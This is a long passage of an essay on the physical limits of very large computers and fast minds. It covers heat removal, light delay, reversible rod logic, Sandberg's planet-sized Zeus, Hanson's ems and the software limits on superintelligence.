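The reply seems right about the thermodynamics, but it assumes nearly ideal engines and close control of very large amounts of matter. A machine like Zeus, which radiates its heat into space, doesn't meet those conditions. Even such a machine may already have a colder sink available. Sandberg mentions Wei Dai's idea of dumping heat into a large black hole. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6×10⁻⁸ K, as long as nothing else falls in.

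Bennett and colleagues find one case where waiting does help. Once a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature, the only temperature difference left is between that matter and the cooling sky. Using this difference as soon as it appears gains almost nothing, but if the civilisation waits until the sky is coldest, the number of erasures it can perform grows in inverse proportion to the final temperature. They are unsure whether this incentive to wait would hold in a more realistic model, because the background radiation becomes so thin that matter can barely exchange heat with it.

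## Which limit is met first as a network grows

Heat, wiring, delay, errors and gravity can all restrict a large machine, but they begin to matter at very different sizes. The simplest way to compare them is to apply them all to the same device, which is again the rod-logic interlock, with its design speed of 10 GHz.

Earley identifies the limit that is met first by calculating the highest computing rate each limit allows at a given size and taking the lowest. She assumes that matter computes as fast as quantum theory permits, so heat becomes the limit at sizes typically below a nanometre. Interlocks run far more slowly, so a block of them can be somewhat larger before heat limits it.

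### A solid block of interlocks

The table below is for a solid cube of interlocks that loses heat through one face. For cubes up to 10 kilometres wide, it assumes Drexler's cooling rate of 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, although Drexler designed that system only for slabs up to a centimetre thick. The planet-sized cube has no coolant outside it, so it radiates from one face at 300 K. The irreversible machine gives off heat at exactly the Landauer limit for each operation. Each entry gives the binding limit and the maximum speed it allows each interlock.

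| Side of the cube | Irreversible machine | Reversible machine | Steps a reversible interlock takes while light crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µm | heat, 1.5 GHz | heat, 4.5 GHz | 0.000015 |
| 1 mm | heat, 1.5 MHz | heat, 140 MHz | 0.0005 |
| 1 cm | heat, 150 kHz | heat, 45 MHz | 0.0015 |
| 1 m | heat, 1.5 kHz | heat, 4.5 MHz | 0.015 |
| 1 km | heat, 1.5 Hz | heat, 140 kHz | 0.5 |
| 10 km | heat, 0.15 Hz | heat, 45 kHz; light delay, 30 kHz, if the whole cube must keep in step | 1.5 |
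| 10,000 km, radiating | heat, one operation in 50 years | heat, 3 Hz | 0.1 |

Heat is the first limit met in every row, and it starts to constrain the network at a thickness of about 0.2 micrometres. A cube of that size contains only 200,000 interlocks, a fifth as many as Drexler's benchmark computer.

Light delay comes much later because heat has already slowed the interlocks down. Let f₀ be their top speed and d₀ the thickness at which heat begins to bind. A reversible block of thickness d runs at f₀√(d₀/d), and light takes a time d/c to cross it. During the crossing each interlock takes (f₀/c)√(d₀d) steps, which reaches 1 at

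d = (c/f₀)²/d₀.

Light travels 3 centimetres in one step at top speed, so d, the crossover size for delay, is 4.5 kilometres. The crossover size for heat is 0.2 micrometres, and the product of the two sizes is the square of 3 centimetres. Better cooling or lower friction lets the block grow larger before heat becomes a limit, but it also reduces the size at which delay becomes a limit by the same factor.

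The computing speed of an irreversible block is inversely proportional to its thickness. Light therefore crosses a block of any size in about five millionths of a computing step, so signal delay never becomes the limit.

These figures depend on the geometry. A ball cooled over its whole surface has six times as much cooling per unit volume as a cube of the same width cooled through only one face. The ball's crossovers are at diameters of 1.2 micrometres for heat and 750 metres for delay. If a reply has to come back within the same step, the cube's delay crossover falls from 4.5 kilometres to 1.1 kilometres.

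Cooling matters even more. To radiate 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, a bare surface in space would have to be at about 6,500 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. A large machine there would need radiators, with about 1,800 times the area of the cooled face if they ran at 1,000 K. Without radiators, and with the machine's surface at 300 K, the delay crossover moves out to about a million kilometres for the cube and 160,000 kilometres for the ball. The largest diamond ball that can support itself is about 20,000 kilometres across by Sandberg's estimate, so gravity would stop the machine growing before delay mattered. If friction did not rise with temperature, a surface at 1,000 K would bring the cube's crossover back to about 8,000 kilometres, so gravity comes before delay only in a fairly cool machine.

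### When the parts have to communicate

The table is most accurate for work that splits into independent pieces, such as searching a large set of possibilities. Only heat limits the speed of such work until errors or gravity also become limits. The table also works for simulations in which each part exchanges data only with its neighbours, provided that a drive mechanism keeps neighbours synchronised.

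Long-range traffic meets a limit at a smaller size. Suppose each interlock sends one bit to the other half of the cube for every million operations. With links 0.1 micrometres wide that each carry 10¹⁰ bits a second, wiring becomes the binding limit at about 0.3 millimetres. If rods rather than light carry the signals, delay becomes the binding limit from about 14 micrometres, because the size at which this happens depends on the square of the signal speed.

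If the units run independently, as in a Brownian computer, synchronisation can limit a network almost as soon as heat does. Units of that kind in a one-kilometre cube would synchronise at only about 2 Hz, close to the speed of the irreversible machine. Earley therefore recommends that programs for very large reversible computers synchronise as rarely as possible. Rod logic probably avoids most of this slowdown because its parts share a drive.

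Slowing a machine down does not keep it unified if its builder also enlarges it as far as the lower heat output allows. Sandberg's later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, considers a radiating ball of quantum-dot logic. Slowing it to 3 percent of full speed cuts its heat by a factor of 1,000, so its largest radius rises from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The distance light covers in one step rises only about 32-fold. The larger ball therefore contains about 30,000 times as many regions that can each stay synchronized internally but not with one another.

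### How the order depends on the assumptions

A growing network would meet the heat limit before the light-delay limit even if the estimate of interlock friction were wrong by a factor of ten. An error of that size would put the start of the heat limit anywhere from 0.02 to 2 micrometres, and the start of the light-delay limit anywhere from 450 metres to 45 kilometres. The order is the same for a solid mass of Drexler's benchmark computers, where heat becomes a limit at 0.1 millimetres and delay at about 900 metres. To reverse the order, a builder would have to raise the heat threshold above 3 centimetres, 150,000 times its value for the example device.

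Light delay might be the first limit for a network built from helical logic. Helical logic has an entropy coefficient 7,000 times smaller than that of rod logic, and its switches are so large that far fewer fit into each cubic centimetre. If a refrigerator could remove entropy as fast as Drexler's channels do, a block could be about 380 metres thick before heat slowed it below 10 GHz, whereas light delay would become a limit at 3 centimetres. But helical logic is meant to work at 1 K, and nobody has designed a refrigerator that removes entropy that fast at that temperature.

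A cubic centimetre of interlocks could run at about 1.2 GHz instead of 45 MHz if it were spread into a sheet 26 centimetres square and 15 micrometres thick. Light could just cross that sheet in one step. A thinner, wider sheet could run faster still, but signals could no longer cross it in one step. This shape is therefore the best for work that needs the whole machine in step, and the machine reaches its heat and delay limits together. An ideal irreversible machine with the same number of elements does best as a sheet 60 centimetres square, running at about 500 MHz. Reversibility's speed advantage thus falls from a factor of about 290 in the solid cube to little more than two.

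A builder can also run some elements faster than others. Earley points out that heat from different parts of a machine adds up, so a large slow population can share the cooling with a small fast one. If half the one-centimetre block's cooling went to interlocks at full speed, one in 100,000 could run at 10 GHz while the rest ran at 32 MHz. In a larger block, light delay would start to affect the fast interlocks at 3 centimetres, a much shorter distance than for the slow ones. Earley notes that differences in structure or temperature between regions also generate entropy, so the boundary between regions should not grow faster than the machine's outer surface.

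Coolant needs room, which the table ignores. Sandberg's post models this by requiring the pipes at each depth to carry all the heat produced further in. By its equation, a ball of quantum-dot logic one kilometre in radius would have only 0.5 percent of its volume left for computing at full speed, and 86 percent at 3 percent of full speed. (The post prints about 0.1 percent for the first case, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

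The planet-sized entry is the least reliable because it leaves out errors. The cube can shed the heat from erasing only about one bit per interlock every 50 years. If cosmic rays or faulty parts cause errors more often than that, correcting them uses all the cooling capacity, leaving none for computing. At Sandberg's illustrative rate of one non-thermal error per element every million seconds (about 12 days), a ball of interlocks radiating at 300 K would reach this point at a radius of only 19 kilometres. Errors could therefore limit a reversible machine well before it reached the size of a planet.

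### Zeus with friction

Sandberg gives 10⁴⁹ operations a second for Zeus, but the corrected number of nodes reduces this to 5×10⁴⁰. Both figures assume that every node takes a step each picosecond without friction. The later post puts the heat from quantum-dot logic at about 62,000 watts per cubic metre. At that rate the shell of nodes would give off 9×10²² watts, far above its heat budget of 10¹⁰ watts.

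Since an adiabatic device's heat output falls as the square of its speed, the nodes would have to run about three million times slower. Each would take a step every 3 microseconds, and Zeus as a whole would perform roughly 2×10³⁴ steps a second. This rough estimate assumes that the 62,000 watts applies to picosecond switching and that friction keeps falling with speed over the whole range.

Filling the same shell with interlocks gives a larger total, about 10⁴³ gate operations a second, if their entropy coefficient is the same at 4 K as at room temperature. The total is larger because each node has room for 7×10¹⁴ interlocks, though each would operate only once every three seconds. A node's step would probably involve many gate operations, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

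Much of the slowdown comes from keeping Zeus cold. At 300 K its surface could radiate 5×10¹⁷ watts, and the quantum-dot nodes could run about 7,000 times faster if each operation produced no more heat than it does at the lower temperature. If the heat per operation rose in proportion to temperature, they could run about 800 times faster.

### Thermal noise in a single element

One objection to the claim that networks meet limits first is that thermal noise constrains each element on its own. Frank argues that irreversible logic has to lose about 40 kT per operation to withstand noise. If he is right, a single layer of irreversible interlocks at 10 GHz would give off 14 kilowatts per square centimetre, more than Drexler's cooling can remove.

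The objection is largely right for irreversible machines. Each element must use enough energy to resist noise, and the resulting heat limits the network before it can have a second layer. The objection is much weaker for reversible machines, which can recover most of that energy.

Noise could also become a problem as a network grows. Correcting errors produces heat, which raises the temperature and causes more errors. In Sandberg's analysis, a ball that is too large for its working temperature heats itself in this way. With barriers of 10⁻¹⁹ J, heat from error correction becomes a serious problem at around 2,400 K, but the machinery would probably break well below that temperature.

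### Chips and data centres

Another fair objection is that power density is an old problem. Frank and Knight described cooling as a major concern for computer designers in 1997. Sandberg calculates in his post that a ball giving off 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a density he bases on current processors, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres if it cooled itself by radiation, even at 3,600 K.

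This supports the claim more than it undermines it. A processor is itself a network, and heat already keeps it running slower than its transistors could. A data centre spreads its processors over racks and halls, which makes them easier to cool but adds delay because the cables between them are longer, the same trade-off as in the flattened sheet of interlocks.

Ordinary chips do show that the heat limit need not wait for nanocomputers or for very large machines.

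### The claim step by step

Chemistry does limit a single molecular element, as the claim says at the start, but heat would keep even one full layer of interlocks far below that limit. If the interlocks changed state 5×10¹² times a second, the most the speed of sound would allow, the layer would give off about 4,300 times as much heat as Drexler's cooling can remove. With that cooling, the layer could reach about 76 GHz if friction kept rising in proportion to speed.

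The step about heat and surface area is the best supported. It rests on geometry and conservation of information, and its place in the order stays the same even if the estimates of rod logic's properties are far off.

The step about signals and wiring is true, but it combines two limits that differ greatly in importance. Wiring can restrict a machine smaller than a grain of sand if its parts exchange a lot of data over long distances. Light delay matters in a tightly packed reversible machine only when the machine is hundreds of metres or several kilometres across, and it doesn't matter in an irreversible one.

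If the conclusion is about binding limits, it holds for densely packed machines. A network of interlocks has to slow down before its parts reach their own top speed. But the network need not be large, because heat becomes the binding limit in a cube too small to see. Light delay and gravity, the limits that require great size, come last.

### Limits that come earlier on Earth

A builder might run out of money or power long before reaching most of these sizes. Frank and Knight expect manufacturing to become very cheap, so they allow their machines as many processors as they can use. If it doesn't, slow reversible machines look less attractive, because a one-centimetre block contains 50,000 times as many interlocks as a full-speed film of the same area but does only 224 times as much computing.

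Power would be a problem even if the hardware were free. A one-metre cube of interlocks that used all of Drexler's cooling on one face would draw 100 megawatts. A cube 350 metres on a side would draw 1.2×10¹³ watts, which is Freitas's figure for total human energy consumption in 1998.

All of that energy ends up as heat, and Freitas also estimated how much heat the Earth could tolerate. Climatologists had speculated that an artificial release of about 2×10¹⁵ watts, around 1 percent of incoming sunlight, might melt the polar ice caps. Freitas adopted 10¹⁵ watts as a fairly liberal limit. That is about 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and 83 times the power people used in 1998. The figure is a judgement about what climate would be acceptable rather than a hard limit, and it covers only the heat that machines release directly, not warming from greenhouse gases.

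Freitas applied the limit to microscopic robots that give off 10⁷ watts per cubic metre. The Earth could support about 10⁸ cubic metres of them in continuous operation, or around 10¹¹ kilograms. Shared among ten billion people, that is 10 kilograms of robots each, giving off 100 kilowatts.

Interlocks at full speed give off 50 million times as much heat per cubic metre, so two cubic metres of them would reach Freitas's limit for the planet. A hundred thousand cubic metres running at 45 MHz would produce the same heat as those two and do 224 times as much computing. Irreversible computers can't make the same gain by running slowly. At room temperature, all of them together could discard at most 3.5×10³⁵ bits a second within the limit, however good their design.

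A network may also reach the Earth's heat limit of 10¹⁵ watts before it is limited by light delay. A single cube that used Drexler's cooling on one face would reach the heat limit at 3.2 kilometres on a side. Any larger cube that stayed within the limit would have to run so slowly that light could always cross it within one step. A ball cooled over its whole surface would reach the light-delay limit first, at 750 metres across, while producing about a fifth of the heat allowed.

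Freitas argues that planetary engineering would not overcome the limit. Giant sunshades in orbit would devastate photosynthesis without greatly reducing the concentration of heat at the surface. Even without an atmosphere, and so without a greenhouse effect, Earth could release only about 2×10¹⁶ watts and stay at its present average temperature.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that an Earth-like planet could lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1 percent a year. Freitas's figures give a similar timescale. At that rate, energy use would grow from its 1998 level to 10¹⁵ watts in about 440 years and equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 960.

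Reversible computing would let people compute more within the same power limit, but Freitas suspects that they might then insist on a stricter limit, perhaps about 10¹³ watts, to better protect the environment. He concludes that in the long run, the only way past the limit is to put the machines in space.

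## What heat and delay imply for the speed and size of a mind

Signal delay and heat limit minds of any design. These two limits are enough to estimate how far a mind could spread out and how many fast minds could run close together.

### How far a mind can spread

The human brain has a delay ratio of about 1, meaning a signal crosses it in roughly the time of one local step. Sandberg bases this on a width of 0.1 metres, nerve signals travelling at 100 metres a second, and neurons that take about a millisecond per step. His later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives a range of 0.1 to 10, because delays within the brain vary from a few milliseconds to a tenth of a second.

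Light is three million times faster than those nerve signals, so a mind that used light to send its signals could be far larger than a brain. A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. Sandberg concludes that a human-like mind running at human speed could extend about that far, more than twice the width of the Earth, before delay slowed it down. The distance shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up, to 30 kilometres at a thousand times human speed and 30 metres at a million times.

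The 30,000-kilometre figure is a high estimate. Light travels only 300 kilometres in one millisecond, the time a neuron takes for one step, so a mind that large would have a delay ratio of about 100. It would work only if neurons that need quick replies from each other stayed close together and only the slower processes spanned the whole distance. A brain with every fibre stretched by the same factor would probably start to slow down at a size between 300 and 3,000 kilometres.

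If the mind is a solid object, heat limits its size much sooner. The brain gives off about 14,300 watts per cubic metre. In a later post, Sandberg calculates that a ball with this power density, cooled only by its own radiation, could have a radius of at most 2 kilometres even at 3,600 K, where molecular matter melts. At 300 K the largest radius is about 10 centimetres, not much more than that of a human brain. Hardware filling a ball 30,000 kilometres across at 300 K would have to give off about 150 million times less heat per cubic metre than the brain does.

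### Fast minds in conversation

*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an H+ Magazine article by the engineer Keith Henson, applies the same reasoning to groups of uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. Henson infers from human reaction times that the brain has an equivalent clock rate of about 200 Hz. An upload running at 200 MHz, which isn't fast for a computer, would therefore think a million times faster than a person. Henson expects people to want such speeds because intelligence is attractive and one way to seem intelligent is to think faster than everyone else.

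The size of a community then follows from how long its members will wait for a reply.

1. Henson allows two seconds between speaking and hearing a reply, as on a slow telephone line. In that time light can travel 300,000 kilometres and back.
2. For minds running a million times faster, two seconds of experience last two microseconds, so they must live within 300 metres of each other.
3. A ball 300 metres across has a surface of about 283,000 square metres. If each mind occupies a 10-centimetre cube, a single layer holds 28 million of them.
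4. Each mind draws 20 kilowatts. A litre of water a second can carry that away while warming by about 5 °C, so Henson puts the ball in the deep ocean.

The single layer makes cooling simple, because water can flow straight through each mind to or from the hollow middle, but it also limits the population. With Drexler's cooling rate of 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, the same surface could carry away the heat of 1.4 billion such minds. Delay sets the width of the community, but its population depends mainly on how much heat the hardware gives off. Henson assumes hardware a thousand times as efficient as the brain. Without that improvement, each mind would draw 20 megawatts, and even Drexler's cooling could support only 1.4 million.

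Henson also thinks delay rules out surrounding a star with computers, but some of the figures are wrong. At a million times human speed, a message to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to take about a day and a half, not three days. A message across the Earth's orbit and back would seem to take about 63 years, not 2,169. That is still most of a human lifetime, but a much weaker reason to think a society would break up.

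Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote *Reversible Agents*, replied in *Henson On Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted most of the numbers, though he said the 10-centimetre size "could be way off", but rejected the two main assumptions. He argued that uploads don't reproduce through sex, so competition would select against spending heavily on seeming attractive, and that running a million times faster should cost a million times more. He also argued that the range of easy conversation has never determined the size of cities or cultures. People shared integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and the size of a city has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour.

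The second objection seems to rule out a 300-metre limit on culture. If societies have held together with delays of weeks, a delay of a day and a half need not divide the Earth. The 300-metre figure better describes the range of comfortable conversation. Tim Freeman, a reader of Henson's article, added that even if organised communities had to be small, each could found others like itself, so computers might still fill the universe.

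### The Age of Em

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the fullest attempt to work out what a society of fast minds would be like from the cost of their hardware. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before they can build equally capable artificial intelligence in other ways. He calls the resulting mind an em, short for emulation.

The chapter *Scales* estimates how fast ems could run. Signals travel at 0.5 to 120 metres a second in nerve fibres and at about half the speed of light on circuit boards. An em with brain-sized hardware could therefore run between one million and 300 million times faster than a human before signal delay limited its speed. Its speed also depends on how long it takes to compute when each neuron fires. Real neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in 1.5 picoseconds.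 If a program could simulate one firing in 10,000 switching times, the em would run about a million times faster than a human, provided that energy and cooling were cheap enough.

The brain does many things in parallel, so an em can run faster by using more processors at once, and the cost of running it is roughly proportional to its speed. According to the book's *Introduction*, this holds from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Hanson expects the typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human. A robotic body that felt natural to an em at this speed would be two millimetres tall.

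The speed of each processor is a separate choice. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, derives the cheapest speed for reversible hardware. Suppose a builder rents N processors at a price p each and runs them at speed s. The heat from each one grows as s², so energy and cooling cost qs² per processor, where q is another price. The cost per unit of computing is

(pN + qNs²)/(Ns) = p/s + qs.

The cost is lowest when p = qs², which means the builder spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. Running the processors at twice the best speed raises the cost by only 25 percent. According to Quanta Magazine, reversible chips that run slowly may also need so little cooling that builders can pack them closer together, which would shorten the delays between them.

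Hanson infers from the equal split in spending that pipes would take up about half the volume of an em city. This inference is less secure than the equation, because the energy and cooling budget covers power as well as pipes. The pipes would bring in a slurry of ice and carry out water near boiling point, so the hardware would be that hot too. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects these cities to be near the poles and the sea, where cooling is easier. Many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, would live in a few such cities.

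Hanson argues that cooling would not limit a city's size, because the pipes would branch repeatedly and take up only the same additional fraction of the city's volume each time that volume doubled. The city could not keep growing this way indefinitely, because the surface law still applies, and in a city twice as wide the coolant has to cross each square metre of surface twice as fast.

At the size of Henson's ball, though, Hanson's scheme looks feasible. If hardware filled half its volume, the ball would hold about seven billion minds and give off 140 terawatts. The cooling water would have to enter at about 2.5 metres a second if inlets covered half the surface and the water warmed from freezing to boiling. This is five times Drexler's cooling rate, and seven such balls would give off nearly all the heat that Freitas thought the Earth could tolerate from machines.

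In Hanson's book, ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signal delays are shorter than their reaction times, so ems running at a thousand times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other. That distance matches a subjective reaction time of a tenth of a second for light to make the round trip. Henson allows a two-second wait, so Hanson's requirement is 20 times stricter.

| Speed relative to a human | Greatest width of one mind (Sandberg) | Meeting distance (Hanson) | Telephone distance (Henson) |
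|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km | 15,000 km | 300,000 km |
| 1,000 | 30 km | 15 km | 300 km |
| 1 million | 30 m | 15 m | 300 m |
| 100 million | 30 cm | 15 cm | 3 m |

Ems running at a thousand times human speed can meet across a large city without noticeable delay, which is one reason not to run faster. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists several influences on an em's speed. Some ems need to match the pace of the machines they control or the people they talk to. Faster minds have an advantage in negotiations and in projects that must finish quickly, and one fast manager can coordinate work that would otherwise take several people. Bosses would therefore tend to run faster than their workers. The chapter *Variations* puts typical speeds within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed, and suggests they may slowly fall as cities spread and signals take longer to cross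 them.

Communication would also affect energy use. Hanson expects ems on reversible hardware to agree on when to undo the messages they exchange, much as in a scheme he proposed in 1992.

Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. A review by Econlib (2016) was harsher, saying that the reasoning in Hanson's book was not rigorous even if one granted that ems were possible. A shorter piece from Econlib (2016) argued that the analysis tacitly treats ems as being just as human as biological people, and that an author who was truly agnostic about this would have given about half the book to the lives of biological humans rather than about 2 percent.

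That criticism is mostly about whose lives matter, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic of heat and delay. A different doubt, about how human ems would remain, matters more for the distances in the table, which are based on human reaction times and patience. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked why a fast em would have to match its whole mind to the speed of a conversation when it could talk through a separate process that ran as slowly as necessary. An em that could do this would have no fixed limit on how far away its friends could live.

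### The dispute over planet-sized minds

Henson has long had misgivings about making one mind from a very large collection of computers, arguing that a mind is not really "of one mind" if much of it lacks current information about the rest. Henson expects minds to run as fast as they can, and so sees no future for computers the size of the Moon, let alone swarms around stars. A larger machine has more memory and processors but takes longer to combine information from all its parts.

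How much signal delay limits a mind's size depends on how fast the mind runs. Light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, which would hardly matter to a mind running at human speed. At a million times human speed, the same crossing would seem to take nearly 12 hours, so a planet-sized mind that had to think as a whole at that speed would be unworkable.

Sandberg replies that it wouldn't have to. A person can react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement by themselves, and slower, higher-level systems step in when needed. People often believe they consciously started actions that lower-level systems began several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them. They also experience themselves as a single mind despite these delays, and even after surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle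 of nerves between the two halves of the brain.

Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more layers could be much larger and still be unified at its highest level. That level would be very slow, but the fast levels below would do most of the work, so the mind would seem to itself to be acting in real time. The later post extends the idea to societies. To a civilisation made of fast local groups, the outside world could seem to move at a convenient pace, even if it seems frozen to individual members.

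The brain is good evidence that a mind can have a slow top level, but weaker evidence that the number of layers can keep growing. The slowest processes in Sandberg's example take a few hundred times as long as a neuron's step, whereas a planet-sized computer might need a ratio of millions or billions. Sandberg's point about misplaced credit also suggests that feeling like one mind doesn't prove that a system is one. If the machine's reversible units run independently, the slow synchronisation that Earley describes would add to the delay between levels.

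### Is Zeus one mind or many?

Zeus, Sandberg's planet-sized design, is 18,000 kilometres across, well within the 30,000-kilometre limit, so a top level working at human speed could span the whole planet. This seriously weakens the view that a single mind of this size is impossible.

The lower levels are much harder to unify. Heat limits Zeus's nodes at 4 K to one step every 3 microseconds. Even at that speed, a node would take about 20,000 steps while light crossed the planet. Light travels 900 metres in one step, so Zeus's shell of nodes would contain about two billion regions of that width, each small enough for its nodes to stay synchronized.

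A colder or less efficient Zeus would be more unified, because its parts would run more slowly. With a shell of interlocks, each operating once every three seconds, light could cross the planet 50 times between operations. The whole machine could then work in step, but even if one operation did as much as one step of a neuron, Zeus would need about five minutes for what a brain does in a tenth of a second. Warming the quantum-dot version to 300 K would make it less unified, raising its delay ratio at least 800-fold.

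Unity also depends on how much information the parts can exchange. If all the signal energy turned to heat, each link could carry only 70 bits a second, or seven bits in the tenth of a second that a node needs for about 33,000 steps. Unless the receivers recovered nearly all that energy, most of what happened in one region could never reach the others, and the top level would have to work from brief summaries.

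By Henson's standard, the quantum-dot Zeus is very many minds, because no part of it can keep up with what the rest is doing. But that standard is too strict, since a human brain doesn't fully meet it either. If a mind needs only a top level that receives summaries and can direct the parts below, Zeus could be one mind, and each of its two billion regions might also be a mind. Delay and heat don't determine which of these a builder would get. When a reader asked what a Jupiter brain was, Sandberg answered that it could be a single gigantic intellect or a society of minds living in virtual realities.

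Uranos, the swarm around a star, is a harder case for Sandberg's side. Its average delay is 660 seconds, so a top level spanning the swarm would run several thousand times more slowly than a human mind. That level could still set long-term plans, but the local parts would have to handle anything that needed an answer within ten minutes.

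## Why the limits of such minds are hard to predict

Heat and signal delay limit how many operations a machine can perform and how quickly its parts can exchange results. Knowing both limits exactly for a planet-sized computer still wouldn't be enough to predict how clever a mind running on it would be, because that also depends on how many operations a given piece of thinking takes and on what the builders wanted the machine for.

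### How much computing a brain needs

The human brain is the only hardware known to support a human mind, so estimates usually start with how much computing it does. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reports wide disagreement at a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992. A minority thought the largest computers of that year were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the same computers could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years.

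The two minorities differed by a factor of ten million, far more than the uncertainties in the physics. A tenfold error in the friction of rod logic changes the output of the one-centimetre block only about threefold. But Henson's 300-metre ball, which holds 28 million fast minds in a single layer, would hold about three if each mind needed ten million times as much hardware.

Those opinions are more than thirty years old, but the question is still open. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that scientists have no consensus on how many transistors it takes to work out whether a neuron will fire.

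Even if we knew exactly how much computing a human-level mind needs, we could not predict from that what a million times as much would make possible. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from a "strong" kind that thinks better in some deeper way. He doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. Estimates of how fast an upload could run apply only to the weak kind.

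### How far brains are from the physical limits

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that brains are nowhere near the limits of physics. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if reproducing the effect of one firing took a thousand switchings in a row, a digital mind on existing chips could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They consider a thousand a generous estimate, because biological computation tends to do many things at once rather than in long sequences.

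This is a good argument about speed, because it relies on devices that already exist. It doesn't show how much hardware the mind would need, since the thousand switchings happen in series and many more could happen in parallel. It also leaves out the heat of a compact machine. By the same arithmetic, interlocks running at 10 GHz give a speed of 100,000 times human, but heat slows them to 45 MHz in the one-centimetre block, which reduces the speed to 450 times human.

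The supplement also mentions minds that think millions or billions of times faster than people. A mind that spreads too far is slowed by signal delays, and by Sandberg's estimate, one running a billion times faster than a person could be at most 3 centimetres wide. Whether a human-like mind could fit in that space and shed its heat depends again on how much computing it needs.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limits allow. Calculating that gap requires knowing how many operations the brain performs. The brain uses about 20 watts, which at body temperature would be enough to erase 7×10²¹ bits a second at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If the brain falls short by a factor of a million, it does the equivalent of about 7×10¹⁵ erasures a second. A much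 higher estimate of what neurons do would imply that the brain is more efficient. Even a perfectly efficient brain would leave room for faster minds, because the Landauer limit doesn't restrict how often a neuron can fire.

### Limits of software

Sandberg's review of planet-sized computers covers only physical limits. Sandberg names several "software limits" that it leaves out: what computers can calculate at all, how difficult problems are, how well anyone can write efficient and correct programs, and how fast a mind can gather information. Any of these could stop a mind from getting cleverer long before cooling became the limit.

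In the 1930s, Alan Turing found a limit on what computers can calculate. No program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the first one to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, the second program runs forever, and if it wouldn't, the second program stops. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction. This limit applies to computers of any size, but it restricts little in practice because it only rules out a method that works in every case. A mind could still get the answer right for nearly every program it cared about.

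The difficulty of some problems is a more serious limit. Many scheduling and planning problems amount to finding a combination of n yes-or-no choices that satisfies a list of conditions. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work of trying them all. The table shows how many choices different machines could handle in a year by trying every combination, if testing each one took only one operation.

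| Machine | Operations per second | Choices searched in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-centimetre block of interlocks | 1.1×10²⁷ | 115 |
| Zeus, with its shell full of interlocks | 10⁴³ | 168 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 193 |

For problems like this, the quality of the program matters far more than the size of the machine. Enlarging the computer from the size of a sugar cube to the size of a planet lets it handle 53 more choices. A program that had to test only the square root of the number of settings would let the sugar cube handle 115 more.

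*Universal Limits on Intelligence*, a blog post, argues that limits of this kind apply to every possible reasoner. It relies on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If the conjecture is true, extra intelligence cannot remove that difficulty. But the conjecture concerns methods that solve every case exactly, and useful work often needs much less. Chip designers, for example, settle for good approximate answers to optimisation problems that are hard in this sense. Markov mentions one such method that cut the power use of Intel chips by 30 percent.

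Reliability could also be the limit that such minds reach first. Markov observes that the effort of producing software was growing faster than the effort of producing hardware. Vinge describes a future in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, leaving machines that are very powerful but never "wake up". Nobody has a formula for how large a program can get before its errors become unmanageable, so this limit is much harder to quantify than the limit set by heat.

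However fast a mind thinks, it still has to wait for information from outside. To a mind running a million times faster than a person, a laboratory experiment that takes a week would seem to take about 19,000 years. The mind could plan its experiments better and learn more from each, but nobody knows how far good reasoning can replace observation. It can probably do so far more in mathematics, where a mind needs almost no new data, than in biology.

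### Hardness assumptions that failed in 2026

Computer scientists have rarely managed to prove that a practical problem is hard. Instead, they assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and work out what follows. In October 2026, several of the main assumptions turned out to be false.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³. Decades of work had improved these methods only slightly, and researchers assumed that neither exponent could be lowered. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska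 Williams simplified and strengthened it.

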